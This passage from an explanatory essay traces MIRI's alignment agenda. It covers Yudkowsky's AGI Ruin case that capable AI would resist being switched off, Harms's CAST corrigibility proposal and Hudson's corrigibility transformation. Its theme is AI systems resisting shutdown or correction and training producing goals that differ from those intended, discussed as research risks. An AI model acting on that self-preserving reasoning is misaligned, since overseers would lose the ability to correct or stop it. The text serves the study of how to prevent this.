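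MIRI's new research directions, which it described publicly in November 2018, followed the same reasoning. MIRI wanted new low-level foundations for optimization and ways of thinking that would be transparent to their builders. It also planned experiments on particular alignment problems. Its spending rose from about $2.1 million in 2017 to $3.75 million in 2018. It reported steady progress, though slower than it had hoped.

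In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He was referring to the private research that began in 2017, not to task-directed AGI in general. He didn't know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Part of the problem was that the work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive.

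Soares also explained that this project had tried to find foundations for AI that did not depend on *gradient descent*, the step-by-step adjustment developers use to train neural networks. In 2017, MIRI had raised its estimate of the probability that AGI would resemble existing machine learning, but it had started its most ambitious project on a different kind of AI because it doubted that anyone could make a very capable system safe without more principled methods. Developers continued with gradient descent, so the agenda MIRI had dropped would have been closer to the systems they later built.

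### Sovereign and corrigible designs in *AGI Ruin*

By 2022 Yudkowsky thought people were not on course to build either a safe sovereign or a safe limited AI. In *AGI Ruin* he described two approaches to alignment and warned that people mislead themselves by drifting between them. One is to build a sovereign that wants exactly what coherent extrapolated volition would recommend, so nobody ever needs to stop it. The other is to build a corrigible AGI that doesn't want exactly what people want but somehow lets them correct it. Someone who hasn't chosen between them can dodge every objection by switching to the other approach. They can say that people will correct the AI later if human values are too complicated to teach, and then, when told that the AI would resist correction, say that it will have good values and won't need any.

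He considered the sovereign out of reach because human values are too strange and complicated to teach on the first attempt. The corrigible design seemed less hopeless to him, though still lethally unworkable. He compared it to teaching a system the general rules of arithmetic and then trying to train it to treat 222 + 222 as 555. Training might produce that answer on familiar problems, but a system that can calculate that 223 + 222 = 445, and can subtract 1, can discover the mistake. He thought a system that is good at achieving goals in general would likewise discover that being switched off interferes with achieving them.

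The comparison assumes that developers can't give an AI a useful goal that shutdown doesn't frustrate, which is the question at issue. The answer 444 follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, but a reason to resist shutdown follows from planning ability together with a goal that shutdown would frustrate. Yudkowsky's more direct evidence is that researchers at MIRI had looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts shutdown but doesn't try to cause it, and had not found one. That is a setback for the design, but one group's failure to find such a description doesn't prove that none exists.

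Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky challenged individual parts of the Arbital design. The design would give an AI only the abilities its job requires. Yudkowsky argued that the best methods of solving a problem also apply to problems nobody wants solved, so you can't build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He thought there was no known way to use rewards and sensor readings to make an AI care about particular things in the world, which is the sandwich problem again. He also argued that training a system on a goal, even an exact and simple one, doesn't put that goal inside the system. His example was human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who invented contraception.

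That example shows that a selection process can produce a mind whose goals differ from what the process selected for. It is weaker evidence about how often training will do so, since evolution never inspected its results or changed its methods in response. Developers can do both, although Yudkowsky expected many of the most serious problems to appear only once a system was too capable for developers to fix them.

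### The turn to policy

MIRI changed course in 2023 and announced its new priorities in January 2024. Until shortly before, it had placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI than in an international agreement. One reason for the change was that it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The other was that politicians and the public had reacted to warnings about extinction more sensibly than it had feared. MIRI still thought an international agreement was very unlikely, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

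In the old plan, a task-directed AGI would buy time for people, or copies of their brains, to solve alignment properly. By 2024, Soares and Yudkowsky favoured a plan with a similar final step but no task-directed AGI. Governments would halt AI development, people would find ways to increase human intelligence, and the more intelligent people would solve alignment.

A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argued that MIRI was still working on a pivotal act, an international ban. Taylor replied that when she was discussing such acts at MIRI, people there thought they needed an aligned task-directed AGI to carry one out.

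At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) referred to its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions." A year later, MIRI (2025) said that technical research had stopped being its main focus in about 2022. By 2025 it had one team working on public communication and another on governance, and supported only a small amount of alignment research in house. Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. For 2026, MIRI planned to work out the practical details, such as which laws would let governments monitor AI chips.

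A lack of money was not holding MIRI back. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports donations of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together with the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI intended to use the money for new hires and more ambitious plans. In 2026 it also started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis.

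### Who took the parts further

Several people connected with MIRI continued parts of the agenda after its team broke up. In 2018 Abram Demski wrote about environmental goals, the problem of giving an AI a goal about a real sandwich instead of its camera feed. Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizers to agents that make a series of decisions, and Carey published his tests of quantilizers in 2019. MIRI gave Carroll Wainwright a grant to retrain for alignment work. Wainwright then joined the Partnership on AI and helped create SafeLife, the test in which a program can wreck the green patterns around it.

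Other groups did most of the later experiments. Researchers at Google and OpenAI had published a partly similar list of problems, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in 2016, and their organizations had far more engineers than MIRI. Side effects and over-optimization turned out to be problems for ordinary AI systems too, so people had reasons to study them without believing in a pivotal act. Fewer people worked on corrigibility, and one of the more ambitious proposals for it came from within MIRI.

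### Harms's proposal

For most of his career, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thought of corrigibility as a collection of separate properties, but in 2023 he decided that he had been confused. In *0. CAST* (2024), he argued that corrigibility is one fairly simple disposition, and that obedience, conservatism, openness, low impact and willingness to shut down all follow from it. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target", because Harms wanted corrigibility to be the AI's only goal. He presented the work as independent research that others at MIRI might not endorse.

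Most designs give an AI some other goal and then add corrigibility, which creates a conflict between the two. Suppose an AI assigns 10 points to painting a fleet of cars and 6 to obeying a shutdown order. If it can't do both, it finishes painting. Raising the value of obedience to 11 works only until the AI gets a job worth more than that. Harms would assign no points to the painting itself. The AI would paint the cars because its *principal*, the person or group it answers to, had asked it to, and it would have no separate interest in finishing if they changed their mind.

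If Harms's proposal works, the designers wouldn't need a complete impact measure or a perfect definition of the task. An AI that wanted to remain correctable would have its own reason to avoid large, irreversible changes, since those are the hardest for people to correct. In effect, Harms proposed replacing many of the agenda's separate problems with the single problem of making a system that wants only to remain correctable.

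He hoped that people could survive building an AI that was only almost corrigible, because it might help its makers find and fix its flaws and so become more corrigible over time. But the pressures Yudkowsky described might instead make it less corrigible, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger. Unlike Christiano, he didn't expect corrigibility to emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences. He also objected to the common practice of training for corrigibility alongside other good qualities, since any of those could give the AI a reason to resist correction.

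Harms also tried to define corrigibility mathematically, but according to a later note on his page, the definition failed catastrophically. He came to doubt that an almost corrigible AI could be improved as reliably as he had suggested, especially without a better theory. Even a perfectly corrigible AI could be misused, because it would serve a dictator as readily as anyone else. He most wanted the world to stop developing more capable AI until the science had caught up.

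One reader thought the same benefits might come from Drexler's approach of giving each AI a small job, and pointed out that teams of Claude models were already writing software this way. That may work as long as people or ordinary programs divide up the work, but if another AI divides it, that AI's goals matter again.

According to Wilbin's summary of an October 2025 interview with Harms, essentially no experiments had followed Harms's proposal, and nobody had trained a model on it or built a benchmark for it. Much of MIRI's pessimism is also hard for outsiders to check. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a discussion from September 2025, one participant suggested that MIRI should have acknowledged in its book that its confidence rests partly on intuitions from its own research.

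*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2025), published the same month as the interview, describes a different method, which turns nearly any goal into a corrigible version. The AI predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could also block any change to its goals without penalty, then chooses the action with the highest prediction. Because the predictions are made as if nobody will change its goals, the AI gains nothing by actually preventing a change. It also considers only the current choice, so it has no reason to prepare for a future dispute.

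Hudson proved that these goals lead to the best performance possible among corrigible goals and give the AI a reason to accept being overridden partway through an action. The method produced the intended behaviour in gridworlds and in language models that received it in their instructions. Instructions are much easier to change than the goals a model picks up in training, so a developer would still have to find out whether training could make a model adopt the transformed goal.
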